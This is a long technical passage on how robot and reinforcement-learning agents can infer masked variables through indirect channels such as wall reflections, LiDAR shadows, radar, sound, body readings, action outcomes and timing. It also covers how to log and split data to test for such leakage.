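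In both of these studies, the sensor faced a single flat wall. In *Simulation-Driven Approach for Occlusion-Based Non-Line-Of-Sight Detection*, Qiu, Olowe and colleagues (2026) used another low-cost sensor to look for a target hidden behind a block in a white box about half a metre wide, where light could take many paths around the block. They trained a network only on simulated measurements, then tested whether it could detect the target in 180 real ones, half of which included a target. It was right in 156 cases (86.67%).

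A small white box returns far more indirect light than a typical room, and the 180 measurements covered only nine arrangements of the target and block. The network also gave lower scores to some targets on the right-hand side. The result shows that the leak can occur without a flat wall, but not how often a robot could detect an object behind furniture in a real room.

### The empty space behind a deleted object

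A designer may also want to hide an object that is in full view of the sensor. One way is to delete every LiDAR point on the object. But the object also kept the laser pulses from reaching the floor behind it, so the scan still has a gap there.

The gap can reveal the object's position and size. Suppose a LiDAR is 1 metre above a flat floor, and a thin panel 0.5 metres tall stands 3 metres away. The returns from the floor stop at the foot of the panel and resume where a pulse that just clears the top comes down. For a sensor at height h and a panel of height a at distance d, that point is at a distance of

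e = d h / (h − a)

In this case, e is 6 metres, so the floor is missing from 3 to 6 metres. Even with the panel's own points deleted, a program can read the panel's distance, direction and width from the near edge of the gap, then calculate its height as h(1 − d/e), which gives 0.5 metres.

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) uses these gaps, which it calls 3D shadows, to detect attacks. An attacker can sometimes make a self-driving car's object detector overlook an obstacle, but the obstacle still leaves a shadow in the scan.

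Their program searches an area 10 metres wide and 30 metres long in front of the car. It divides a thin layer near the ground into cells 0.3 metres wide and groups the empty cells into shadows. It then traces lines from each shadow back to the sensor and looks for LiDAR points along them, because something there must have blocked the pulses. The program follows fixed rules and needs no training.

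In 7,480 recorded street scenes, the program matched 10,259 of 10,426 labelled objects (98.4%) to a shadow. The missed objects were near the edge of the search area, and their shadows fell outside it. The researchers report a false-positive rate of 11.9%, which they attribute to unlabelled objects that also block pulses, such as road dividers and traffic lights. The program's estimate of the distance to an object's near edge was wrong by 1.8 metres on average.

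In this experiment, Hau and colleagues simulated an attack by removing the object's label but leaving its points in the scan, so they didn't directly test a mask that deletes points. Their program uses those points to locate the object and couldn't do so if they were deleted. On a flat floor, the near edge of the shadow could be used instead, as in the panel example, but the researchers did not test this.

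The leak depends on what lies behind the object. If no surface there is within the sensor's range, that part of the scan would be empty anyway. A small object may also fall between the laser beams. Hau and colleagues note that a sensor with fewer lasers needs larger cells, which makes narrow shadows harder to find. Their program took an average of 36.5 seconds per scene, which is too slow for driving but fast enough for someone trying to recover a hidden object from stored scans.

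### Radio reflections

Radar works in darkness, and its signals reflect off walls more predictably than light does. A painted wall scatters visible light because its surface is rough at the scale of light's wavelength. Radio waves are much longer, so the wall reflects them like a mirror, as Penn Engineering's *Robots That Can See Around Corners Using Radio Signals and AI* (2026) explains. This keeps more of the reflected signal travelling in one direction, but it also makes the hidden object appear in the wrong place. For example, if a pulse travels 4 metres to a wall and then 3 metres sideways to a person, the radar shows an object 7 metres away in the direction of the wall.

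*Non-Line-of-Sight 3D Reconstruction with Radar* (Lai, Lan and Zhao, 2025) describes HoloRadar, a system that corrects for these reflections. In the first stage, a neural network converts the raw radar signal into several range images. One gives the distance to the first return in each direction, and the others give the distances to later returns, so objects around a corner still appear in their mirrored positions at this stage.

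The second stage traces each pulse's path in order. It locates the surface that caused the first reflection, works out where the pulse went next and moves the following point to its true position. It then repeats this for later reflections. An error at the first surface would misplace every later point, so the system combines ray tracing with learned corrections.

The researchers mounted the radar on a mobile robot and recorded about 28,000 scans at 32 corners in five buildings, with a person out of sight behind each corner. Both the robot and the person could move. In the examples on the project page (*HoloRadar*, 2025), the reconstructions of hidden people and corridors closely match their real positions. Because there was a person behind every corner, the tests are better evidence of how well radar can locate a person than of whether it can detect that anyone is there. The tests were also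 all indoors.

Lai and colleagues compared HoloRadar with two general-purpose networks that lacked the ray-tracing stage. These networks sometimes missed the person or showed an open corridor as closed. An ordinary robot's network would probably be more like them than like HoloRadar, so it might recover less from the same radar signal.

Radar can also detect hidden objects at much longer distances. In *X-band Radar Non-Line-of-Sight Imaging*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that optical methods work only over a few metres, because light weakens with the square of the distance on every leg of its path and eye safety limits laser power. In their simulations with the same transmitted power, radar had ten times the range. In physical tests, their prototype reconstructed hidden objects up to 40 metres away.

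Radio waves can pass through some materials as well as reflect off them. Lu, Shanbhag and Al Hassanieh (2026) use this in *Seeing through boxes* to reconstruct the shape of objects inside closed boxes. A closed box that hides its contents from a camera may therefore still expose them to radar, although low resolution and noise make fine detail hard to recover.

Wi-Fi is easier to overlook because a robot's designer usually installs it for communication. Sharma and colleagues cite research that used Wi-Fi signals to estimate the number of people in a hidden area. If a robot's observations include signal strength, perhaps so it can avoid areas with poor reception, the designer should check those readings for leaks too.

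### Incidental sound

Sound bends around corners and reflects off walls, so a microphone can detect an object that the robot's cameras can't see. With two or more microphones, a robot can also estimate the direction of the sound from small differences in arrival time. If two microphones are 10 centimetres apart, a sound from one side reaches the nearer one about 0.29 milliseconds earlier, or almost five samples at 16,000 samples per second.

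Combining the microphones into a single channel removes most of this information about direction, but an agent could still infer from the sound that someone is nearby. In the delivery robot example, sound can also reveal whether the door is open, because noise from the next room is louder when it is.

In *Hearing What You Cannot See*, Schulz, Mattar and colleagues (2021) used microphones on a car's roof to detect vehicles approaching from behind blind corners. The sound of a hidden vehicle reflects off nearby walls before it reaches the car, so it may seem to come from the wrong direction. The researchers therefore measured how much sound arrived from each direction and trained a classifier to recognise the overall pattern. The classifier's accuracy was 0.92 when their car was stationary and 0.84 when it was moving.

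The figure for the moving car comes from tests in one type of environment. Because the walls shape the pattern of sound, a classifier that works at one kind of junction may fail at another. A robot that travels the same corridors every day would have a better chance of learning their echoes.

A quiet person can also leak information. In *The Un-Kidnappable Robot* (2023), Yang, Grady and colleagues recorded people walking quietly near a robot and trained a network to estimate their direction from the sound alone. If people are equally likely to be in any direction, guessing without listening gives an average error of 90 degrees, so a consistently smaller error is evidence of a leak.

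Suppose a robot could use its microphone to estimate a person's direction to within about 20 degrees. At 3 metres, that is a sideways error of about 1 metre, which is too imprecise for handing the person an object but good enough to tell whether they are in front of the robot or behind it. This leak may be acceptable if the designer only needs to hide the person's exact position, but the microphone would fail a requirement to hide which side of the robot the person is on.

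### Channels in a simulator

A simulator reproduces these leaks only if it models the physical effects that cause them. If the renderer ignores light that bounces from one surface to another, a hidden person has no effect on a blank wall. If the simulator has no sound, footsteps can't reveal anyone. So a mask could pass every test in the simulator but fail on a real robot.

Even detailed simulations can differ from real sensors in ways that affect results. Behari and colleagues made a virtual copy of every scene in their LiDAR dataset. The simulated histograms looked similar to the real ones, but the laser pulse width, noise and overall brightness were wrong. Correcting these errors made a network trained on the simulations better at locating real objects.

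Qiu and colleagues had a related problem with noise that varied across their sensor's pixels. They recorded the sensor's output with the laser covered and added that noise pattern to their simulated data. Networks trained without the pattern failed on real measurements. So if a detector trained in simulation performs badly on a real robot, the cause may be a mismatch between simulated and real noise, and the real measurements may still contain information about the hidden object.

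A simulator can also exaggerate a leak. Many simulated cameras have no noise, so a brightness change far below a real camera's noise can appear as an exact difference in pixel values. An 8-bit image, which has 256 brightness levels, can register a change of about 0.4% of full brightness. An agent might learn to use differences this small in training and then lose the cue on a real robot.

The designer can look for such effects by rendering the same scene twice, changing only the masked variable, and subtracting one image from the other. All random elements, including noise, must be identical in both images, so that any pixel that differs is affected by the masked variable. The same steps work for simulated range sensors and microphones. They won't find a proxy that only shares a cause with the masked variable, such as skylights that are dark when the ramp is wet, because changing the ramp's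 friction by hand doesn't change the weather.

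## Checking body readings, action outcomes and timing

A robot without a camera, range sensor or microphone still measures its own body. These measurements, called proprioception, include joint angles, joint speeds and motor torques. Many robots also measure egomotion, the change in their own position and heading. Both kinds of measurement can leak information about the outside world, because the outside world affects how the body moves. A robot that stores its last command can compare the commanded movement with the measured one. A designer may overlook this leak because none of these sensors points at the outside world.

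### Comparing a command with its result

The comparison is a subtraction. Let x be the robot's measured position and f(a) the change in position that action a normally produces. The action outcome is

rₜ₊₁ = (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) − f(aₜ)

Suppose the delivery robot commands a step of 25 centimetres and moves 25 centimetres. The difference is zero, so nothing blocked it. If it moves only 3 centimetres, the difference is −22 centimetres and it has probably hit something, such as a closed door.

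The robot needs both the command and the measurement, because without the command, a movement of 3 centimetres could just mean it was driving slowly. As with the staircase switches, a designer who tests the two features separately could miss the leak.

Some variables take more than one action to identify. Suppose a robot's designer has masked its total mass, and the floor's rolling resistance slows it by an unknown amount, c, in metres per second squared. If the motors push with a force F, the acceleration is

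a = F/m − c

A push of 60 newtons produces an acceleration of 1.5 m/s². This fits a 30-kilogram robot on a floor with a resistance of 0.5, but it also fits a 40-kilogram robot on a floor with none. A second push of 90 newtons produces 2.5 m/s², and subtracting one equation from the other removes the resistance:

m = (90 − 60) / (2.5 − 1.5) = 30 kilograms

So a robot can distinguish the effect of its load from that of the floor only if it varies how hard it pushes. Measurement noise makes both estimates less certain, but averaging over many pushes reduces random noise, as averaging over pixels did for the blank wall.

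### How blind agents map a house

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested how much an agent can learn about a building by sensing only its own movement. Their agents moved through digital copies of real houses. At the start of an episode, the agent received a goal's position relative to its own, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Its only sensor measured its position and heading relative to the start. It had no vision, touch or map, so none of its inputs described the walls or furniture directly.

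The controller was a recurrent network that also received the agent's previous action. The researchers trained it in 483 scenes with a reward for getting closer to the goal, measured along the shortest walkable route. The simulator calculated that reward from each house's layout, but the agent received no reward in testing. Across 1,008 test episodes in 18 new houses, the agents stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal 95.1% of the time.

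The blind agents' routes were far from direct. The researchers measured path efficiency as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, counting failures as zero. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, which earlier researchers had trained on a larger set of buildings, averaged 83.0%. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall in its way averaged 46%, even though the researchers told it the better way to turn at each wall.

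Agents without memory almost never reached the goal. When the researchers limited a trained agent to its most recent observations, its performance improved as they raised the limit, up to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travelled 89 metres on average. This probably overstates how much memory the task requires, because the agent had learned to navigate with no such limit. Agents trained with a short memory did better than agents whose memory was cut to the same length after training. Even so, agents trained with 256 steps of memory, the longest limit that was practical for training, didn't match agents with unlimited memory.

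The agents spent most of each episode close to a wall, although their reward favoured direct routes. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that a blind agent in an unknown house can find obstacles only by colliding with them. To check whether the agents could detect collisions without a collision sensor, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the agent's memory. It identified collisions with 98% accuracy, and with 96% accuracy when it used only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

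The paper compares these results with 50% for random guessing. A stricter baseline would be the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, as in the example of the door that is open 90% of the time. The leak is almost certainly large anyway, because in a simulator without noise, a forward step that falls short almost always means a collision. Deleting a collision flag while keeping the position and the last action would therefore remove almost no information about collisions.

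The memory also contained information about the layout of the house. The researchers trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering the open space within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%. When they moved an untrained network with random weights along the same paths, plans decoded from its memory averaged 12.5%. Both networks received the same history, so the difference comes from what training led the agent to store and how easily a decoder could read it.

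Some of the detail in these plans came from what the decoder had learned about houses. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, though the agent might never have touched that wall. For a designer this is still leakage, because anyone who knows what houses usually look like can make the same inference.

The researchers tested whether an agent could use the stored information by copying a trained agent's final memory into a second blind agent and starting it at the beginning of the same route. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. It skipped the first agent's detours and took shortcuts across floor the first agent had never visited. The copied memory was equally useful for the return trip.

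The memory accounts for only about 13 of the 22 points gained, since a second agent that started with an empty memory scored 13 points less than one with the transplant. Roughly 3 of the other 9 points arise because the researchers dropped the episodes in which the first agent had failed, which had counted as zeros in its average.

An agent's memory can also contain less than its history does. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% included at least one detour where the agent looped back on itself, and the decoders recovered the agent's position poorly during these detours. The agents had apparently discarded information that no longer helped them reach the goal. A log would still contain that information, so a designer who wants to keep a floor plan private should test the recorded history as well as the agent.

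Position readings leak even more if the house never changes. In another experiment, the researchers trained agents in a single house, using the same coordinate system in every episode. These agents learned almost perfect routes without following walls, but they never succeeded in a new house. The network's weights could store the layout during training, and the coordinates then identified the agent's place in it. In a fixed building, the robot's position is therefore a proxy for the walls around it, even before it has touched one.

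These results may not fully apply to real robots, because the simulated sensors and motors had no noise, which made every blocked step easy to recognise. On a real robot, wheel slip could look like a light collision, and position errors would build up over a long route.

The other limit is that Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a stored map in agents with depth cameras. The trained agent's memory scored slightly lower than an untrained agent's on the overlap measure (40.1% compared with 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked areas (61.8% compared with 53.1%). The researchers suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. If so, masking a camera could lead an agent to use body readings it would otherwise ignore, and testing the agent with its camera wouldn't reveal this.

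### Load, friction and terrain from a robot's joints

Legged robots provide evidence from real hardware. A walking robot needs to adjust to its load and the ground, but it usually has no sensor for friction or mass. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that estimates the effects of these variables from recent movement, and tested it on a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms.

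In the first stage of training, the controller receives privileged information, meaning simulator variables that it won't have once deployed. These 17 numbers describe the added mass and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network compresses them into eight numbers. The controller receives these eight along with the robot's body readings and previous action, and learns to walk by reinforcement learning. The encoder trains at the same time, so the eight numbers come to represent whatever helps the robot walk.

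The second stage replaces the privileged information. A separate network, the adaptation module, receives the last half-second (50 steps) of body readings and actions and learns to predict the eight numbers, with the simulator supplying the correct values. During data collection, the robot walks using the module's own imperfect predictions, so the module also learns from stumbles. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, while the controller chooses new joint positions 100 times a second.

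The robot's observations were its joint angles and speeds, the tilt of its body and whether each of its four feet was touching the ground. None of them measured friction or mass directly, so the module had to rely on action outcomes.

In simulated tests with changing conditions, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the adaptation module, compared with 76.2% when it received the eight numbers calculated from the true values. With the module switched off, success fell to 52.1%. The half-second history therefore recovered about 89% of the benefit of having those eight numbers. This percentage measures walking performance and doesn't imply that the history contained 89% of the information about any one variable.

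When Kumar and colleagues tried predicting the 17 physical quantities themselves, success was only 56.5%. One reason they give is that different physical causes can have identical effects on the robot's movement, as the load and the floor did in the single-push example. A decoder might therefore estimate friction badly while the agent still adapts well to slippery ground. The decoder's poor result could then falsely reassure a designer who wants to stop the agent from reacting to friction.

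In tests with the real robot, the researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet and covered the robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. In one run that they examined closely, two of the eight estimated numbers changed after the feet began to slip, and stayed at new values after the robot had regained its normal rhythm. This timing suggests that the module's inputs contained little evidence of the oil before the slip.

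The robot's motor controller also shows why masking a force or torque sensor may achieve little. It converts a target joint angle into a torque, in newton-metres, by the formula

torque = 55 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.8 × joint speed

The agent chooses the target and observes the angle and speed. If it has learned the two constants, it can calculate the torque without a torque reading. For example, when the knee is still but 0.1 radians short of its target, the torque is 5.5 newton-metres. If the ground pushes at right angles on a foot 0.2 metres from the knee, the force is 27.5 newtons, about the weight of 2.8 kilograms. A careful estimate would also allow for the leg's weight and friction in the gears.

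Foot sensors aren't essential either. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to climb stairs using only its joint readings, body rotation, direction of gravity, commands and a signal for the phase of its stride. During training, a decoder learned to reconstruct the surrounding terrain from the controller's memory, which encouraged the memory to retain information about the ground. The controller never received the decoder's output.

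The researchers followed one collision with a staircase. When the robot's foot first hit the vertical face of a step, the reconstructed slope rose to about 10 degrees, compared with a true slope of about 17 degrees, and the reconstructed ground still looked nearly flat. At 0.42 seconds the reconstructed slope overshot to more than 28 degrees. By 0.52 seconds the reconstruction clearly showed ground rising ahead. The reconstructed slope moved towards the true value after the robot had planted a foot on the first step, 1 second after the collision. The robot could detect an obstacle from the first contact, but it needed several more contacts to work out the obstacle's shape.

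A linear decoder could still recover terrain information from the layer just before the motor commands, explaining 66% of the variation in forward slope and 54% of the variation in terrain heights. Training rewarded this controller for retaining terrain information, so an ordinary controller may retain less. The result is still a warning that body readings can leak a masked variable, because the controller had no camera, range sensor or foot sensor to detect the stairs it was climbing.

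The simulator made the terrain harder as the robots improved. The blind controller reached an average difficulty level of 5.54, close to the 5.89 reached by a controller that received the terrain heights. A blind controller without memory reached 4.15. In Pan and colleagues' tests on real robots, a humanoid climbed six steps and a four-legged robot climbed three, both after first colliding with the staircase.

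The masked variable can also be a change in the robot itself. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a network to estimate a four-legged robot's payload and each joint's range of movement from 20 steps (0.4 seconds) of history. In simulation, its estimates converged on the true values within about 0.4 seconds of a sudden change. Longer histories improved accuracy, with little further benefit beyond about 50 steps.

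They then ran ten trials in each of four conditions on a real robot weighing 15.7 kilograms. One controller assumed that the body was unchanged, and the other used the estimates:

| Change to the robot | Success without estimates | Success with estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Front-right leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 20% | 80% |
| Front-right leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0% | 30% |
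| Payload of 2.5 kg | 30% | 70% |
| Payload of 5 kg | 0% | 50% |

Each condition had only ten trials, but the estimates helped every time. Predicting physical values directly worked well here, unlike in the earlier attempt to predict 17 quantities. The tests were easier in one respect, because they covered only two kinds of change, which affect the robot's movement differently.

Li and colleagues also tested a simulated controller that received the history but had no separate network for estimating the changes. It generally did worse than the controllers that used estimates, even though its history also carried information about the changes. This is another case in which an agent's failure would be poor evidence that a mask worked.

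### How behaviour changes the leak

The leakage from body readings depends on what the robot does. Suppose a robot walks on a floor that is equally likely to be dry or wet, and each foot presses down with 30 newtons. In a simple model of friction, the foot slips when the sideways force exceeds the friction coefficient times the downward force. With coefficients of 0.6 for a dry floor and 0.2 for a wet one, the foot slips above 18 newtons of sideways force on the dry floor and above 6 newtons on the wet one.

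A gait that pushes sideways with 5 newtons slips on neither floor, so the robot's movements reveal nothing about which floor it is on. A gait that pushes with 10 newtons slips only on the wet floor, and a robot that can detect the slip gains the full 1 bit. A gait that pushes with 20 newtons slips on both, so it reveals the floor only if the robot can measure how far or how fast the foot slides. The same sensors can therefore leak anywhere from nothing to the full bit depending on the gait, and pushing harder doesn't always leak more.

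The same reasoning applies to a damaged joint. If a knee can bend only half as far as normal but the robot's steps are too small to reach that limit, it moves like a healthy robot. The damage becomes measurable when the robot commands an angle beyond the limit. A designer could therefore test a mask on a controller that takes small steps, find no leak, and then deploy a controller whose larger steps reveal the damage.

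An agent may even learn to test for a masked variable because knowing its value is useful. Suppose a delivery robot's load is masked and is equally likely to be light or heavy. The flat route takes 60 seconds. The ramp takes 30 seconds with a light load, but with a heavy load the robot gets stuck, turns back and takes 80 seconds in total. Always trying the ramp first therefore takes 55 seconds on average.

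Now suppose the robot can accelerate hard before choosing, which takes 5 seconds and reveals the load. It then needs 35 seconds with a light load and 65 with a heavy one, for an average of 50. A reward for speed alone is enough to make the test worthwhile, without a separate reward for identifying the load.

Some training methods reward information directly. Let bₜ be the belief about M at step t and H(bₜ) its entropy. A simple bonus pays the agent for each reduction in uncertainty:

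bonusₜ = β [H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁)]

β sets the weight of each bit relative to the task's ordinary reward. The bonus can be negative on a particular step, because a surprising observation can make the agent less certain about M. The expected reduction in uncertainty from taking action a is the conditional mutual information between M and the next observation, given the history so far. An agent that maximises the bonus will therefore choose actions that tend to reveal more about M.

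If M stays the same throughout an episode, the intermediate entropies cancel when the bonuses are summed, leaving β times the drop in entropy from start to finish. Averaged over episodes, this total is β times the leakage, I(M; h). Training on this bonus therefore trains the agent to infer M despite the mask. The designer might not notice, because the bonus may be defined over the whole state of the world with no explicit reference to M. For the gaits above, it would favour the push of 10 newtons over the push of 5.

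Pushing, lifting, braking and turning can each expose a different property, so a designer should list every action available to the agent and ask how each action's result would change with M. The list should include actions that the current agent never takes, since a later agent might learn to use them.

### Time as a proxy

An agent may not need a sensor to exploit timing. If its observations include a step count, it can use the count as a clock. Deleting the count may not help, because an agent with memory can count its own steps.

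Suppose the delivery robot's door starts every episode closed and opens at step 100. The step number then completely determines the door's state. The designer could instead make the door open at a random step between 1 and 100 and stay open. The probability that it is open is then 20% at step 20 and 90% at step 90. Averaged over the 100 steps, the step number still carries about 0.28 bits of information about the door's state and lets the robot guess it correctly about 75% of the time.

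This is more than the 0.189 bits from the earlier cue, whose accuracy was always 75%. The step number is almost useless in the middle of the episode but nearly conclusive at either end.

A delay can reveal a quantity as well as an event. Suppose a robot calls a lift that takes 4 seconds per floor. If the lift arrives after 12 seconds, it was probably three floors away, although the delay doesn't show whether it came from above or below. The robot can therefore work out the lift's distance from the wait, even if the mask removed every reading of its position.

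The duration of an action can also leak the masked variable. Many robots have high-level actions such as "drive to the loading bay", which may run for hundreds of steps before the agent receives its next observation. If the direct route takes 20 seconds and the detour around a closed door takes 35, the duration reveals whether the door was open. Even without a clock, the agent could infer which route it took from the battery level, which drops further on a longer trip.

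Simulators can add timing leaks that don't exist in the real world. For example, a room full of objects might take longer to render than an empty one, and an agent that observes the computer's clock could detect the difference. The designer should give the agent only simulated timestamps, and check whether the end of an episode reveals anything about the masked variable. If episodes stop early only when a hidden person is nearby, an agent that is still running has evidence that nobody is there.

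A well-known case of timing as a shortcut comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 combat scenarios in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier or vehicle and has a limited field of view. Researchers have widely used SMAC to test whether groups of agents can cooperate with incomplete information. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much of that information the agents needed.

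Researchers trained agents whose only inputs were the current step and a number identifying the unit each one controlled, with no observations of allies or enemies. In several scenarios, these agents won as often as agents with the usual observations. In others, they won less often but still performed well. Both training methods failed to produce a good policy from these inputs in only four scenarios.

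This was possible because every episode of a scenario began with the same units in the same places, and the game had little randomness. If the agents repeated the same actions, the enemies did nearly the same things at the same times. The step number therefore removed most of the uncertainty about the enemies before any agent observed them.

Each agent had one other input, a list of its currently allowed actions, which included attacking an enemy only if that enemy was within range. The list therefore leaked information about enemy positions, so the results don't show exactly what agents could achieve from the step number alone. Many environments provide such a list to keep agents from wasting time on impossible actions, and a designer can easily forget that it is part of the retained observations.

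A second experiment also tested how much observations matter. The researchers started with agents trained on full observations, which had learned values that estimate the team's future reward. They then trained new networks to predict those values with every ally and enemy feature blanked out. In all but one of the scenarios tested, the typical error was below 12% of the average value. Knowing how far an episode had progressed was usually enough to predict how well it would end.

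Neither experiment directly measures how much the step number reveals about an enemy's position. Agents could win by repeating a successful sequence of moves without storing any estimate of where the enemies are. To measure the leak, a designer can train a decoder to predict M from the step number alone, then compare its accuracy with that of the best guess that ignores time.

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 to make observations matter again. It varies the types of unit and their starting positions from one episode to the next, and gives different units different ranges of sight and attack. Agents that relied on the step number could no longer learn a good policy in any scenario. In a harder version, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to keep seeing it. This version also removes the list of allowed actions, which agents could otherwise use to work out which enemies were within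 range.

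## Collecting data for a leakage test

The designer can use the search for proxies to choose which channels to record. The log should also include channels that aren't suspected proxies, because later analysis can't identify a leak through a channel that wasn't recorded.

### What to log

At each step, the log should include the true value of M and everything the agent received, in the form the agent received it. If the robot's software shrinks the camera image, the designer should store the shrunken version. The log should also include timestamps, rewards, actions, lists of allowed actions and error codes. For example, a "path blocked" error from the motor driver reveals that a door is closed. A penalty for bumping into the door also reveals this if the agent keeps learning from rewards after deployment.

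Each value of M has to be paired with the observation from the same moment. Suppose the simulator closes the door after taking the camera image but before writing M to the log. The log then pairs a closed door with an image of an open one, and the light on the floor seems less informative than it is.

The designer should keep every step of each history. A log of every tenth frame might miss a brief flash of light, and it would separate the two staircase switches if the robot passes them a few frames apart. If the agent keeps its memory between episodes, the designer also has to keep those episodes in order.

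On a real robot, M needs its own sensor, such as a magnetic switch on the door frame. Errors in that sensor hide some of the leakage. If the switch is wrong 5% of the time at random, a cue that always shows the door's true state will match the switch's log only 95% of the time. For a door that is open half the time, the measured leakage will be 0.714 bits instead of 1 bit.

Each episode also needs labels for its room, its simulator seed (the number that sets the random events) and the policy that chose the actions. These labels are for sorting the data, so the decoder must not receive them.

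### Randomised and natural data

The designer should collect a randomised data set and a natural one. In the randomised data, the simulator sets M by a coin toss in each episode, independently of the room, the weather, the time and everything else. In the natural data, M takes whatever values it would take in use.

Randomised data isolate the effects of M. The researchers Ay and Polani defined a matching quantity, called information flow:

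I(M → O) = Σₘ p(m) Σₒ p(o | do(m)) log₂ [p(o | do(m)) / Σₘ′ p(m′) p(o | do(m′))]

Here do(m) means that the experimenter sets M to m. As *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) explains, this removes any dependence from a common cause. If M just happens to equal m, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

Leakage can differ completely between natural and randomised data. Suppose the warehouse ramp is wet exactly when it rains, which is half the time, and the brightness of the skylights matches the weather 90% of the time. Brightness then carries 0.531 bits about the ramp in natural data and none in randomised data, so a designer who collected only randomised data would approve a mask that fails in the warehouse.

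Setting M by hand also stops the agent's actions from affecting M. Pressing a door's button is evidence that the door is open only if the button still controls the door. *Directed Information* (2026) splits the mutual information between two sequences into a flow in each direction. For a door and a robot's record, one flow comes from the door's influence on the record and the other from the robot's influence on the door. Randomising the door at every step removes the second flow. If the coin toss sets only the door's starting state, the button can still change the door afterwards.

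A common cause can also hide a leak. Suppose an open door brightens the corridor floor, but staff open the door only in the evening, when the corridor's own lamps are dim. The two effects might cancel in natural data. Randomised data would reveal the light from the door, and the robot could start to exploit that light if the staff changed their hours.

Even without a common cause, randomised and natural data may give different leakage in bits, because the coin toss changes how often each value of M occurs. For example, the 90% light cue carries only 0.211 bits if the door is open 90% of the time instead of half. The designer should use natural data to judge a mask for a particular building, and randomised data to find which channels respond to M.

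### How the policy shapes the data

Leakage also depends on the policy used to collect the data. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent's policy can create correlations between its observations, an effect called policy confounding. In one example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a small maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour. A trained agent takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other. From then on, its location alone reveals which signal it saw, a leak of 1 bit. If the agent moves at random, its location carries no information about the signal.

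The trained agents came to rely on this correlation. When Suau and colleagues added ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, agents trained with PPO, a method that learns only from the current policy's runs, could no longer choose the right goal. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored runs of earlier policies, did well when the store held 100,000 steps but worse when it held 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze but was not enough in a second environment. All the experiments used small grids, and the paper does not establish how common the problem is in realistic settings.

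That second environment is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculates how often an agent at the door end is carrying the key, for policies that choose the best action with different probabilities. If a designer masked the key, location would be a proxy for it, and the remaining uncertainty follows from the entropy formula:

| Probability of choosing the best action | Probability of having the key at the door end | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
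|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 83.2% | 0.65 |
| 60% | 93.1% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.01 |

The corridor and the sensors are the same in every row. As the agent improves, an observer can infer more about the key from its location, so a test on data from early in training would understate the leak.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two variables are unrelated because the policy that gathered the data never revealed their relation. In *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes*, Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez (2019) choose which variables a robot should consider when planning, partly by estimating the mutual information between them. They limit the search to variables that the robot's actions can't affect, such as the movements of other agents in a crowd. They warn that other variables might appear independent only because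 of the policy used to gather the data. The robot whose small steps hid its damaged knee is one example.

Using a policy that can see M causes a different problem, because its actions can depend on M directly. In an Atari example from *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the demonstrator sees its opponent, but the opponent's position is masked from the learner. Shots to the centre look better in the demonstrations than they are, because the demonstrator chose them while it could see the opponent. In a leakage test, a demonstrator that brakes early for closed doors would reveal the door's state through its actions. The masked robot can't respond to the door's state directly, so the test would overstate the leak.

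The designer should therefore gather data with at least three policies, all restricted to the retained observations. Data from the deployed policy shows how much leakage to expect in use. A random policy reaches places that the deployed one avoids. A third policy, trained with a bonus for reducing uncertainty about M, favours actions that reveal M, such as the gait that slips only on a wet floor. This policy may not find the most revealing behaviour, but it gives some warning of what a later agent could learn to do.

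The designer should analyse each policy's data separately. In the coloured maze, suppose half the visits to each path come from the trained agent and half from the random one. The path then matches the signal 75% of the time, and the pooled data show a leak of only 0.189 bits, although the trained agent leaks a full bit.

### Holding out whole episodes

A decoder needs separate data for training and testing. Splitting the frames at random would be a serious error, because frames from the same episode could end up in both sets. Suppose the door stays open or closed for a whole episode, and in one episode with an open door, the camera sees a box at an odd angle. The decoder can learn from the training frames that this box goes with an open door. It would then score well on test frames from that episode even if nothing in the image depended on the door.

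Machine-learning researchers call this "data leakage", meaning that information about the test has reached the training data. It is a separate problem from leakage of M, though it can easily be mistaken for it. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy and very smooth learning curves among the warning signs.

*The frame-level leakage trap* (Woo, 2026) measured the effect of splitting frames at random, using an animated film with 23 scenes. The task was to separate each image into surface colour and shading. Three kinds of network scored 1.6 to 2.0 decibels higher, with roughly a third less squared error, when the training and test frames came from the same scenes than when the test scenes were new. With longer training, the gap exceeded 10 decibels, which is a tenfold difference in squared error. The study covered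 only one film and a different task, but a robot's neighbouring camera frames also resemble each other.

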